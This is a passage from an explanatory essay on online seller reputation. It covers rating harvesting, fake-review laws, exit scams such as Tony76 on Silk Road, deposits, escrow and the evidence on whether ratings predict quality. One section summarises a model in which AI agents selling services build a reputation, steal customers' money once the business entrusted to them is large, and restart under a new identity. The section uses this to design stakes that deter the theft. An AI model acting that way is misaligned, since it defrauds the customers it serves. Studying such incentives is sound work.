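positive rating if q − p ≥ e

negative rating if p − q ≥ e

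In all other cases the customer stays silent. The customer in the second period sees the rating but not the price behind it.

In the first period, a low-quality newcomer can either copy the price of high-quality newcomers, which earns money at once but disappoints the buyer, or sell at a loss in the hope of a positive rating. The paper focuses on the case in which a good reputation is valuable enough for some low-quality newcomers to sell at a loss. Not all of them do, because a positive rating becomes worth less as more of them use this strategy.

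Let γ be the share of newcomers that are good, δ the share of poor newcomers that copy the high price, and q_h and q_A the quality of a good newcomer and of the established firm. Poor goods are worth nothing in the model, so the highest price that a good newcomer can charge in the first period is

p = γq_h ÷ (γ + (1 − γ)δ) − q_A

The fraction is the quality a buyer expects at this price. If a fifth of newcomers are good, their goods are worth $40, and the established firm's are worth $10, a good newcomer can charge $3.33 when half of the poor newcomers copy its price and $10 when only a quarter do. Harvesting therefore helps good newcomers at first, because fewer poor ones imitate them. It hurts them in the second period, when buyers can't tell their positive ratings from those others earned with discounts. If harvesting becomes too common, customers no longer leave the established firm even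 for a newcomer with a positive rating, and good newcomers stay out of the market too.

The model also implies that making it easier to rate can make ratings less informative, because a discount then buys more good ratings. In the kettle example, if the effort of rating is spread evenly between $0 and $40, a quarter of the buyers who come out $10 ahead leave a rating. The seller who loses $200 on 100 poor kettles therefore gets 25 good ratings at $8 each. If the site simplifies its form and halves everyone's effort, the same discount brings 50 good ratings at $4 each.

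Doubling the number of ratings per sale would do no harm if sellers behaved as before, because good sellers would also get twice as many. But it halves the cost of harvesting positive ratings through discounts, which can attract more poor sellers. If 20 good newcomers and 10 discounting poor ones each make 100 sales, two-thirds of the positive ratings belong to good sellers. If the lower cost attracts 10 more poor sellers, that share drops to half. Amazon stopped requiring written text with product ratings around 2020, on the grounds that more ratings would reflect buyers' experience more accurately. *Harvesting Ratings* argues that this reasoning overlooks how sellers will respond.

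It is uncertain how strong the effect is in practice. The paper cites several studies in which higher prices lowered ratings. One found that a 1% price increase on Yelp reduced average ratings by 3% to 5%. That rate cannot hold for large increases, since a 10% rise would then cut a four-star average to between 2.0 and 2.8. The eBay rebates are weak evidence for the paper's mechanism, although the paper cites them as support. Cabral and Li controlled the delivery and sold by auction, so no poor seller could respond with discounts. Their result shows that buyers were lenient, which can happen with or without harvesting.

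### Showing the price that raters paid

The paper's preferred remedy is to link each rating to the price paid. A customer who sees that 50 people praised a kettle at $10 knows this is weak evidence about the same kettle at $30. In the model, low-quality newcomers then have no reason to harvest. Making ratings harder to leave would also discourage harvesting, but good newcomers would get fewer of the ratings they need.

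A site could instead ask for a separate rating of value for money, or give less weight to ratings from buyers who paid very little. Lower weights would also penalise honest sellers for cutting prices, so the paper suggests using them only for sellers with few ratings. No such system can detect the refunds arranged on Facebook, because Amazon's records show that those reviewers paid in full.

Even buyers may not want perfectly informative ratings. In the model, they benefit when ratings are reliable enough to bring newcomers into the market, but more reliable ratings than that let a proven seller charge more. Gandhi and colleagues similarly found that distrust of ratings strengthens price competition.

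### What the law prohibits

Authorities acted against fake reviews under general consumer law long before they had rules specific to such reviews. In 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York about fake reviews of its own business. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid fake reviews, against a seller of weight-loss supplements on Amazon.

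In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule, effective that October, that bans creating, selling or buying reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and lets the FTC seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

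Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment. It also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes, whereas the American rule mainly targets the businesses that write, buy or sell them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. Before using these powers, it obtained promises from Google and Amazon under the older law. Google agreed in January 2025 to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught inflating their ratings, and in June Amazon agreed to take stronger action against sellers who do the same.

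The Facebook refunds clearly break the American rule, because sellers pay them only to buyers who leave five stars. A rebate like the one in Cabral and Li's experiment probably makes ratings more favorable, but it does not break the ban on conditional payments, because buyers receive it whatever they write. Neither law prohibits a new seller from selling at a loss.

Much of the work of finding fake reviews falls to the platforms, whose interests only partly match those of buyers. In simulations by Gandhi and colleagues, fake reviews eventually harm the platform, but quietly deleting them is the worst policy for its short-run revenue. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the platform loses the inflated sales, while shoppers trust the ratings no more than before because they never notice the deletions. The most profitable policy in the model is to convince the public that enforcement is strict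 and to block only as many fakes as that requires.

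## Building a good rating in order to cheat later

A seller whose ratings are all genuine can also mislead buyers. As with the $8 phone cases, the seller may have earned those ratings while honest selling was more profitable than cheating. A good rating brings in more and larger orders, often paid in advance, and at some point keeping the money without sending the goods may be worth more than keeping the account. Taking the payments and disappearing is called an exit scam.

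### What a seller gives up by cheating

The temptation depends on how much the seller can take now and how much the account would earn if the seller stayed honest. Take a seller who makes a profit of $100 a week and for whom a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today. This weekly discount factor of 0.99 reflects impatience and the chance that the business will end for some other reason. Counting from this week, the seller's future profits are worth

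100 + 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.99² + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = $10,000

If a seller's account is worth $10,000, stealing a $500 advance payment is not worth losing the account. But if a customer pays $12,000 in advance for a shipment of cameras, the seller gains $2,000 by keeping the money and losing the account.

Opening a new account reduces the loss. If a replacement account would be worth $4,000 next week, it is worth $3,960 today, and any payment above $6,040 makes cheating profitable. In general, with weekly profit π, discount factor δ and a new account worth W next week, a seller gains by stealing an amount X if

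X > π ÷ (1 − δ) − δW

How much a seller would lose by cheating depends as much on the seller's plans as on the profits. A seller who plans to retire after ten more weeks of trading has only about $960 to lose. One with an extra 5% chance each week of losing the account anyway has about $1,700 to lose, but buyers see the same 100% score in every case.

Many people wouldn't steal any amount of money, and others are deterred by fear of legal consequences. The comparison shows how much a rating alone deters a seller who has no moral objection to stealing and no fear of the law.

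### The top seller on Silk Road

Silk Road was an anonymous website where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. A cheated buyer could hardly go to the police, so the site held payments in escrow until the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived. Sellers with established reputations often asked buyers to release the money early.

According to O'Neill's *How the Deep Web's biggest 4/20 sale*, a seller called Tony76 became the most popular on the site within three months. In spring 2012, Tony76 announced a sale for 20 April, a cannabis users' holiday, with big discounts, prizes and, for the first time, delivery outside North America. Some parcels came late, and when buyers complained, other customers defended the seller. Tony76 then alleged that buyers were inventing losses to get refunds, and began requiring everyone to pay before delivery. Within a week of 20 April, it was clear that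 nobody was receiving goods from the sale. Tony76 last logged in on 25 April. Observers estimated the takings at between $100,000 and $250,000.

A newcomer who demanded money in advance would have attracted few orders. Tony76's rating brought him more orders and persuaded buyers to give up escrow. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, a seller who earns less than $1,000 a week gains more by taking $100,000 than by staying honest. A drug dealer also risks arrest. If that risk is 5% a week, the discount factor falls to about 0.94, and even a profit of $5,000 a week would not be enough to keep a purely selfish seller honest.

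Christin (2012) was recording the site's listings and ratings at the time for *Traveling the Silk Road*. One of the five best-selling items vanished after 25 April, and users suspected its seller of leaving without filling a large number of paid orders. Christin does not name the seller, but the date and circumstances match Tony76's. Just before 20 April, the item's price had dropped by 20%. In hindsight this was a warning, because the discount was much steeper than the others.

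Buyers had little warning from the site's ratings. Of the 184,804 that Christin collected, 97.8% were positive. Buyers mentioned paying early in 20,884 of them, and 1.6% of these were negative, compared with 1.4% overall. Christin infers that established sellers generally did not abuse early payment. That can be true even though one of them, Tony76, stole a large sum, because a percentage counts each rating equally, and buyers who paid him directly, outside the site's system, could not leave a rating. According to Ormsby, in *Red Pill, Blue Pill or No Pill?*, the most respected Australian seller on Silk Road, EnterTheMatrix, later held a sale on much the same terms, and the parcels did not arrive.

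Exit scams were the exception on such sites. For three types of drugs on the anonymous market Hansa in March 2017, *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets* (Espinosa, 2019) estimated an average probability of more than 83% that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods. Ratings also partly predicted which sellers would last. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) followed sellers on eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2023. In seven of them, each extra point in a seller's average rating was associated with a 33% to 64% lower risk of disappearing at any given time.

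However, the ratings did not predict which sellers would disappear in the following one to three months. Sellers also leave because they retire, move to another site or go to prison, so this is not a direct test of fraud. But we would expect the same result if some sellers plan their exit. A seller's average reflects months of honest trading, and the victims of an exit scam see no reason to complain until their parcels are overdue.

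### When a better reputation increases the temptation

A seller with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models which effect is stronger. The paper focuses on AI agents that sell services under identities in a public registry such as ERC-8004, but the mathematics applies to any seller who can easily start again under a new name.

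The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1, the score F and the depth M of the track record behind it. They determine v(F, M), the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. The volume is zero if either number is zero, so a perfect score with no history attracts nobody. In the paper's numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.4 gets 0.6, or 60% of the maximum.

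In each period the agent either works honestly or steals, with these immediate payoffs:

honest work: f·v − a·k_S·v − c(q)

theft: (θ − k_S)·v − k_R

An honest agent also chooses how well to do the work. Higher quality q has a higher cost c(q) but improves the future score. After a theft, the agent starts again under a new identity with F and M close to zero. The other symbols are below, with values from the paper's examples.

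| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fee for honest work, per unit of business | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of the business that the agent can steal | 0.70 |
| k_S | Stake: a deposit lost after a theft, per unit of business | varies |
| a | Cost per period of tying up one unit of deposit | 0.03 |
| k_R | Fixed cost of starting again | 0.05 |
| β | Discount factor per period | 0.90 |

The easiest case to work out has no stake, and reputations change so slowly that the agent can treat them as fixed. Honest work then brings in f·v in every period, which is worth f·v ÷ (1 − β), or 0.6v. A theft brings in 0.7v at once, minus the cost of starting again. Since the gain from theft grows faster with v, only the fixed cost of starting again keeps small agents honest. By the paper's formula, agents with a volume below about 0.45 stay honest, and those above it steal. Customers who choose the agent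 with the best record therefore lose their money.

With a discount factor of 0.95, by contrast, future fees are worth 1.2v and no agent steals. Without a stake, reputation makes theft more tempting when θ is greater than f ÷ (1 − β) and less tempting when θ is smaller. A buyer who knows only the score cannot tell which condition holds.

### How large a stake is enough

A stake makes theft less profitable. For a first estimate of the necessary size, Gatta and colleagues compare the payoffs in a single period and leave out the cost of quality. For the agent with the best possible reputation, theft and honest work pay the same when the stake is

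(θ − f − k_R ÷ v(1,1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Here v(1,1) is the volume of business at a perfect score with the deepest possible record, which is 1 in the examples. With the values in the table, the threshold is

(0.70 − 0.06 − 0.05 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.61

The agent would have to deposit about $61 for every $100 of business in hand.

The researchers call this threshold myopic because it covers only the current period. An agent who steals also loses the future income from its reputation, so a smaller stake may be enough to deter theft. But a thief also avoids the cost of doing good work, which makes theft somewhat more attractive than the formula implies.

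The future has by far the larger effect in this example. If reputations barely change, the paper's longer formula gives a necessary stake of about 0.08, or $8 for every $100 of business. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, using the values in the table and very slow changes in reputation. As they raised the stake from 0 to 0.3, the combinations of F and M at which theft was the better choice disappeared.

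They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest the myopic threshold as one way to set it. In this example, that threshold would be nearly eight times the stake needed. Tying up that much money would cost an honest agent about 30% of its fees, compared with 4% for the smaller stake.

The smaller figure depends on the assumption that a thief's new identity remains almost worthless. Tony76 reached the top of Silk Road in only three months. Where newcomers win trust that fast, a thief loses less by stealing, so the stake has to be larger. In the computer solutions, the simple formula was very accurate when the reputation moved a thousandth of the way to its new level each period, but less so when it moved a tenth or a fifth of the way.

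Theft was generally the better choice in fewer cases when the thief had to start again with a new account than when they kept the old one with a lower score, because the old account still had a long track record. Lowering a cheat's score therefore deters theft less than closing the account, unless a new account is worth more than the damaged one. All these results come from illustrative values, since nobody has measured θ or k_R in a real market.

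### What happened after a first bad rating on eBay

Most sellers never attempt an exit scam, but they may take less care once their reputation is worth less to them. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, looked for signs of this in the complete feedback histories of 819 eBay sellers who had traded coins, laptops or soft toys in late 2002 and early 2003. They used the number of ratings as a stand-in for sales and counted neutral ratings as negative.

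In the 2010 published version of the article, a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. In the 2006 draft, both rates were 7%. At the published rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 163 a week after ten weeks of growth, or about 43 after ten weeks of decline. Sellers therefore had good reason to protect a spotless record.

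Further negative ratings did much less damage to sales, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. Cabral and Hortaçsu explain both facts with a model in which buyers don't know whether a seller is good or bad. In their model, a bad seller with a perfect record works hard to keep it. After the first negative rating, the seller has much less to protect and makes less effort, so more sales go wrong.

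Buyers may account for part of the pattern. The mistaken ratings on eBay showed that people are more willing to leave a negative when they can see that someone else already has. Later negatives would arrive faster if sellers made less effort or if buyers became franker, and researchers cannot separate the two effects using feedback histories alone.

Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. Some may have taken payment for orders they never meant to fill, or neglected their last orders because their ratings no longer mattered to them. Others may have left because a run of bad luck ruined their record. The pattern fits the incentive comparison, but it is weak evidence of deliberate fraud.

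The histories also show that a typical seller started out as a buyer. Because eBay combined buyer and seller ratings, a new seller could begin with a good record without having sent a parcel.

### Why a long record can weaken the incentive

Reputation restrains people most while others are still forming an opinion of them. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), the economist Holmström studied managers who work hard to convince employers of their ability. As results accumulate, each new one changes employers' opinions less, so managers have less reason to work hard. Their effort lasts only if their ability keeps changing, so that employers always have something to learn.

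The Bayesian estimate for seller ratings also changes less with each new sale as a seller's record grows. After 10 good sales out of 10, the next sale moves the estimate to 92.3% if it goes well and to 84.6% if it goes badly, a difference of 7.7 percentage points. After 1,000 good sales out of 1,000, the difference is 0.1 points. If buyers judged sellers by this estimate, an established seller could skip the bubble wrap with almost no damage to their reputation.

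Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved more generally that when others see only imperfect signs of a person's conduct, that person cannot forever keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be in their interest if others knew what they were really like. Buyers who are almost sure that a seller is scrupulous will blame a broken lamp on the courier, so a seller who is only pretending can save money on packing. But a seller who does this regularly has more breakages than a scrupulous one, and buyers can eventually detect the difference.

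The theorem means that a good reputation does not guarantee that a seller will always keep behaving in the way that earned it. But it concerns the very long run and gives no date by which buyers will find out. It also does not apply to a seller for whom honesty is profitable even when buyers know that the seller is selfish, for example because they would all leave after the first theft.

In the model of Gatta and colleagues, honest agents with a longer track record put in at least as much effort as others. This seems to contradict Holmström, but the two models update the score differently. In Holmström's model, each new result counts for less as the record grows, whereas in theirs the latest feedback always has the same weight, as it does with the forgetting factor that Jøsang and Ismail proposed. A marketplace that gives recent ratings a fixed weight can therefore keep a veteran seller's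 incentive from fading, though its scores will be less precise.

### Starting again under a new name

Someone who has ruined an account's reputation needs only a new email address to look like an honest beginner. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this affects everyone else. Players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

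When names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer in the next round and escape punishment. The players can prevent this by requiring newcomers to cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. This makes an old name worth keeping. On eBay, the equivalent might be lower prices for new sellers.

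If a share α of the players leaves in each round, the average gain per round is about

1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

With permanent names, the group would get nearly all of the possible benefit. With free names, when a tenth of the players leave each round, it gets 94.7%, a loss of about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Distrusting newcomers is therefore a reasonable response to free names, even though honest beginners have done nothing to deserve it.

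Players in this model leave at random and never know which round is their last, so they cannot plan a final theft the way an exit scammer, who chooses when to leave, can. Friedman and Resnick mention work by Tadelis in which people who can secretly sell their name when they leave stay honest until the end, because a damaged name sells for less. But after such a sale, customers rely on a record that someone else earned.

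They also propose an identifier that a person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks each applicant's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary do this without seeing the pseudonym, much as someone could sign a letter inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. A banned seller who returned under a new pseudonym would have no certificate, which would give buyers a reason to be wary.

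### What the remedies cost honest sellers

A remedy can make theft less attractive by reducing how much the seller can steal or by increasing what the seller loses by stealing. The table shows how several remedies of the second kind affect the seller who earns $100 a week, assuming for now that the deposit earns enough interest to cost the seller nothing.

| Arrangement | Theft pays above |
|---|---|
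| New account worth $4,000 next week | $6,040 |
| Same, with a deposit of $5,960 | $12,000 |
| No second account possible | $10,000 |
| No second account, and a 50% chance of having to repay the money | $20,000 |

A once-only identifier would not prevent the theft of the $12,000 consignment, because it stops the seller from starting again under a new name but leaves them with the money. Verifying the seller's legal identity does more because it lets the victim sue. But it also excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and suing a seller in another country may cost more than the goods.

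The deposit looks cheap only because of the assumption about interest. If it earned nothing, and the seller could make 1% a week by using the money elsewhere, holding $5,960 would cost $59.60 a week and cut the profit from honest trading to $40.40. This would lower the value of the account so much that theft would pay above $6,040, the same threshold as without a deposit. However, 1% a week is a very high return. At 0.1%, the deposit would cost $5.96 a week and theft would pay above about $11,400.

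Gatta and colleagues found the same turning point. When a is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to steal, although under their assumptions it never leads an honest agent to do so. They also proved that a larger stake can make honest agents work less hard, because each extra customer earns them less profit. They suggest paying interest on the deposit or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for.

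Friedman and Resnick show a different drawback of entry fees. When some people are much richer than others, a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out altogether. They see one advantage of fees over forfeitable deposits, which is that nobody has to decide who has cheated.

Escrow reduces how much a seller can steal, ideally to nothing, but the seller has to wait for the money. For a seller who borrows at 1% a week, a two-week wait on a $1,000 order costs about $20, a fifth of the profit at a 10% margin. Dishonest buyers can also deny that a parcel arrived. Cabral and Hortaçsu note that eBay traders in the early 2000s used the optional escrow service for only a small fraction of sales.

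Sellers with good ratings can also talk buyers out of escrow, as Tony76 did. *Measuring the Demand Effects of Formal and Informal Communication* (2018) describes how anonymous drug markets responded by putting a "No Finalize Early" label on listings that did not require early payment, and by fining or banning sellers who used it falsely. Some buyers apparently take this risk into account. Chun (2019), in a student paper on cocaine listings, found that prices with and without escrow differed even though nearly all sellers had high ratings, and took this as a sign that buyers expected some of them to disappear.

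Whoever holds money in escrow faces the same temptation as a seller. Evolution was the largest anonymous drug market of its day and was known for its stability when its operators took the site offline and kept all the money in traders' accounts and in escrow. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) reports that users needed two or three days to realise what was happening. Honest sellers lost their ratings as well as their money, because they had to register again on other sites. Krebs on Security (2019) reported accusations of a similar theft against three men who ran Wall Street Market, which had about 1.15 million customers. A large, legally registered company is a safer holder, since it has far more to lose and its owners cannot easily disappear.

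With a buyer guarantee, the marketplace refunds cheated customers itself. This protects buyers, but it deters dishonest sellers only if the marketplace can recover the money from them. Otherwise, honest sellers pay for the thefts through their fees. Friedman and Resnick add that insured buyers have less reason to choose carefully, which weakens the market's punishment of bad sellers.

A marketplace could keep these costs down by using escrow only for the part of a seller's orders that would make theft worthwhile. It could pay the seller in the example up to $6,000 for goods that buyers have not yet received, and hold anything above that until delivery. But the right limit depends on the seller's plans, which the marketplace cannot see. For the seller who intends to retire in ten weeks, the limit would have to be below $960.

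## How well high ratings predict good service

Most sellers with high ratings never attempt an exit scam, and someone placing an ordinary order mainly wants to know which sellers do their job well. Ratings can help with that even when they are all inflated. If poor sellers usually score 91% and good ones 99%, a buyer who knows this can tell them apart.

### Recognising a good seller after 25 sales

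In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) make the strongest case that high ratings predict good service. They calculated that 25 sales are enough to classify an eBay seller correctly about 95% of the time, even though most unhappy buyers stay silent.

In the researchers' model, every seller is permanently either high quality or low quality. Each purchase is either a good or a bad experience, and both types of seller sometimes provide bad ones, but low-quality sellers do so more often. To estimate how much more often, the researchers surveyed 1,000 American online shoppers in October 2022. They called the low-quality type "not-so-good" in the survey because eBay removes the worst sellers. On average, respondents thought that 69.5% of new sellers are high quality, and that a purchase goes well 88.4% of the time with a high-quality seller and 49.3% of the time with a not-so-good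 one.

These are opinions, but they are plausible. Together they imply that about 76% of purchases from new sellers go well, slightly below the 79% to 81.5% that Dellarocas and Wood estimated for coin auctions.

A buyer in the model starts with a 69.5% belief that a new seller is high quality. After one positive rating, the belief becomes

(0.695 × 0.884) ÷ (0.695 × 0.884 + 0.305 × 0.493) ≈ 80%

A negative rating instead lowers it to 34%. Negatives move the belief further because high-quality sellers seldom earn them.

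Buyers in the model leave honest ratings, but not after every purchase. The probability that they leave a rating is at least 73.6% after a good experience and at least 7.5% after a bad one. Both probabilities rise when the purchase changes the buyer's opinion of the seller. The researchers chose these values to make simulated sellers resemble those who joined eBay in March 2011, then simulated 10,000 sellers. Classifying every seller as high quality would be right 69.5% of the time. After 25 sales, of which about 17 were rated, the best classification was right 95.2% of the time.

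The model matches how often the real sellers received ratings and how many of these were negative. But it reproduces less than a tenth of the extra ratings that followed a mistaken negative on eBay, and those extra ratings were important evidence for the theory that buyers rate when they learn something. This mismatch is a bigger problem for the theory than for the 95% figure, which depends mostly on the two minimum probabilities.

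A more serious limitation is that buyers in the simulation can see which sales nobody rated. At the minimum rating probabilities, a high-quality seller gets about 16 positives from 25 sales, while a low-quality seller gets 9 positives and one negative, with the other 15 sales unrated. Much of the information therefore comes from the unrated sales, which effective percent positive also reflects. Someone who saw only 17 ratings and judged sellers by the number of negatives would be right about 83% of the time.

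In the long run, the survey's high-quality type of seller would have a percent positive of 98.7% and its low-quality type 90.6%. Few real sellers score as low as 90.6%, since even 98% was only at the tenth percentile in Nosko and Tadelis's data. The sellers a buyer chooses between are therefore probably more alike than the survey's two types.

Buyers take longer to tell high-quality sellers from others when the two types perform more similarly. In the 2022 version of their work, Hui and colleagues assumed that purchases go well 95% of the time with high-quality sellers and 80% of the time with other sellers. Under those assumptions, a typical high-quality seller needs about 100 sales, with 65 to 70 ratings, before a buyer can be 95% sure of the seller's type. If every buyer left a rating, fewer than 50 sales would be enough.

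The 2022 version also gives a reason to doubt that sellers' types are fixed. Among sellers with at least 86 sales in their first year, the share of sales that led to a formal claim rose by about 0.1 percentage points with every ten further sales by the same seller. The average was only 1.2%, so this is a noticeable decline in service.

Comparing groups of sellers gives some evidence, independent of the model, that ratings reflect service. The 141,138 sellers who joined in March 2011 had an average percent positive of 91.7%, and buyers filed formal claims over 2.0% of their sales. For the busiest 1% of these sellers, the average score was higher, at 98.7%, and the claim rate was lower, at 0.6%. However, because this comparison is between small and large sellers, it can't show how well the score separates two sellers of the same size.

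### What buyers pay for an established name

Buyers act as if ratings were informative. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with a postcard dealer who had a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. The dealer also opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. The dealer offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under a new one.

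The dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under new names. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 18%, so the size of the premium is uncertain. Part of it may also come from returning customers. Counting each bidder once per lot, people who had previously left feedback for the dealer made up 24% of bidders on the established seller's lots and 11% on the new sellers' lots.

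*Reputation and adverse selection* (Saeedi, 2019) found that reputation explains much of the variation in prices between eBay sellers. In Hui and colleagues' data, successful new sellers got about 10% less for their first sale than they got for comparable goods by their 156th sale.

A small premium can matter to a seller who trades often. A dealer who sells 50 lots a week at a premium of $1.20 each earns an extra $60 a week. With the weekly discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, that income has a present value of $6,000, which the dealer would lose by ruining the account.

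The experiment shows that buyers value a good record, but it didn't test whether the record predicts better service. The same dealer packed and posted every lot, so people who bought from the new accounts got equally good service for less. Buyers' caution about the new accounts was still reasonable, because they couldn't know who owned them.

Resnick and colleagues also report some direct evidence that ratings predict service, from eBay sales on one day in February 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no others, 0.7% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating. Among those who already had exactly one neutral or negative rating, 2.5% did. The second group had only 280 sales, seven of which led to a neutral or negative rating, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

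Buyers in the postcard experiment seem to have missed negative ratings. The researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more matched pairs of lots. The accounts with negatives sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but eBay's listings then showed only the number of positives minus negatives, so buyers had to open another page to see whether anyone had complained.

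### Percentages, badges and perfect scores

In March 2003 eBay also began to display each seller's percentage of positive ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu compared auction prices of coins, laptops and soft toys before and after the change. They found no clear relation between a seller's share of negative ratings and the price before the change, but afterwards one more negative per 100 ratings was associated with a price about 10% lower. The estimate is rough because their data end about two weeks after the change, but it fits the explanation that buyers in the postcard experiment never saw the negative ratings.

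If buyers respond mainly to the displayed score, rounding can give a single rating far too much influence. For the Amazon seller with 1,020 ratings in the earlier example, one more positive rating could raise the displayed score from 98% to 99%.

A badge creates a similar jump. *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026) notes that eBay's Top Rated badge appears in search results. Buyers therefore see it before they open a listing. Under the Canadian rules described earlier, a seller with defects in 0.49% of transactions can have the badge, but one with 0.51% cannot. A seller with hardly any defects gets the same badge as one just inside the limit.

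How eBay awards the badge also affects what sellers do to get it. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2025) studies a redesign of the badge and describes the choice between basing it on buyers' ratings and basing it on administrative records, such as the number of orders a seller cancels. Ratings are closer to what buyers experience, but they also depend on things outside the seller's control. If careful sellers can lose the badge because of slow couriers, they have less reason to be careful. Sellers have more control over cancellations, but a low cancellation rate does not show that the goods matched their description.

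The eBay evidence gives little support to the idea that some buyers distrust a perfect score and prefer a slightly imperfect one. Sales that had been growing began to shrink after a seller's first negative rating, although worse service at the time could have contributed. In the postcard experiment, a negative rating made no measurable difference.

### Baseball cards that experts graded

Prices show what buyers believe about sellers, but testing those beliefs requires examining the goods. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, did this with baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Professional graders score cards from 1 to 10, and a card graded 7 is worth about half as much as one graded 8. Many cards on eBay had no professional grade, so buyers had to rely on the seller's description.

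Jin and Kato first watched 1,124 auctions in 2001. Buyers paid 33% to 51% more for ungraded cards that sellers described as near perfect than for ungraded cards with modest descriptions. Many of the sellers' claims were implausible. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional grade of 10 sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers called a 10 sold for an average of $94. Grading cost no more than $20, so a seller who believed the claim would have had the card graded.

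The researchers then bought ungraded cards and sent them to a grading company. Of the 100 purchases they analysed, four cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit. Nine of these 11 frauds came from the half of the sample with the boldest claims. Because the researchers had deliberately chosen so many bold claims, the 11% fraud rate overstates the risk in the market. They roughly estimated a rate of 3% for all online sales of such cards, including graded ones.

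Sellers' feedback scores helped to identify fraud. The typical score was about 45 among sellers who cheated and about 200 among the others. These are averages on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very large sellers from dominating. The score was eBay's running total of feedback, so the result shows the value of a long record more than the value of a high percentage. Having negative ratings did not predict fraud. Jin and Kato suggest this is because sellers who would have been badly hurt by negative ratings had already abandoned their accounts.

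Among the 89 authentic cards, by contrast, sellers' feedback scores were unrelated to the professional grade. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about 0.3 grades between cards from two sellers when one has ten times the other's score. The likely reason is that buyers mostly rated whether the sale went smoothly. Judging a card's condition can take a magnifying glass and some expertise, so a buyer who paid for a 9 and got a 7 might not notice the difference and leave a positive rating.

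Higher scores generally meant less risk, but two of the fraudulent sellers had deliberately built up good ratings to find victims. One completed seven sales honestly, then waited more than three weeks until eBay had deleted the details of what had been sold. Of that seller's next 27 auctions, 25 were fraudulent, all within a single week. The other had a score of 128 before a run of 31 negative ratings.

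### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

Product ratings did poorly in a similar comparison. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average Amazon user ratings with Consumer Reports test scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, car seats and smoke alarms. According to CU Boulder (2016), the university of one of the researchers, the product with the higher user rating also did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, 57% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.2.

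The study tests the general assumption that a high average rating means high quality. It has little bearing on whether sellers are honest, since a seller can promptly deliver a mediocre helmet exactly as described.

Several marketing researchers published replies. In *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, Winer and Fader (2016) argued that a low correlation was to be expected, partly for statistical reasons. One such reason could be that many products have few reviews, as De Langhe and colleagues noted. If products' true average ratings typically differ from one another by 0.3 stars, and individual ratings of the same product by 1.2 stars, then with ten reviews per product, chance variation would shrink a true correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22. Buyers may therefore be better judges than the 57% suggests, but the average a shopper sees, based on the same ten reviews, would still be only weakly correlated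 with quality.

Another defence is that users and laboratories measure different things. A cyclist who has never crashed can judge a helmet's comfort, looks and value for money, which matter to the next buyer, but needs a laboratory test to know how well it absorbs an impact. On this view, both scores may be accurate. The defence is reasonable if shoppers read the stars as a measure of satisfaction, but De Langhe and colleagues found that people trust them as a guide to objective quality. The stars also failed to predict resale prices, which this defence explains less well.

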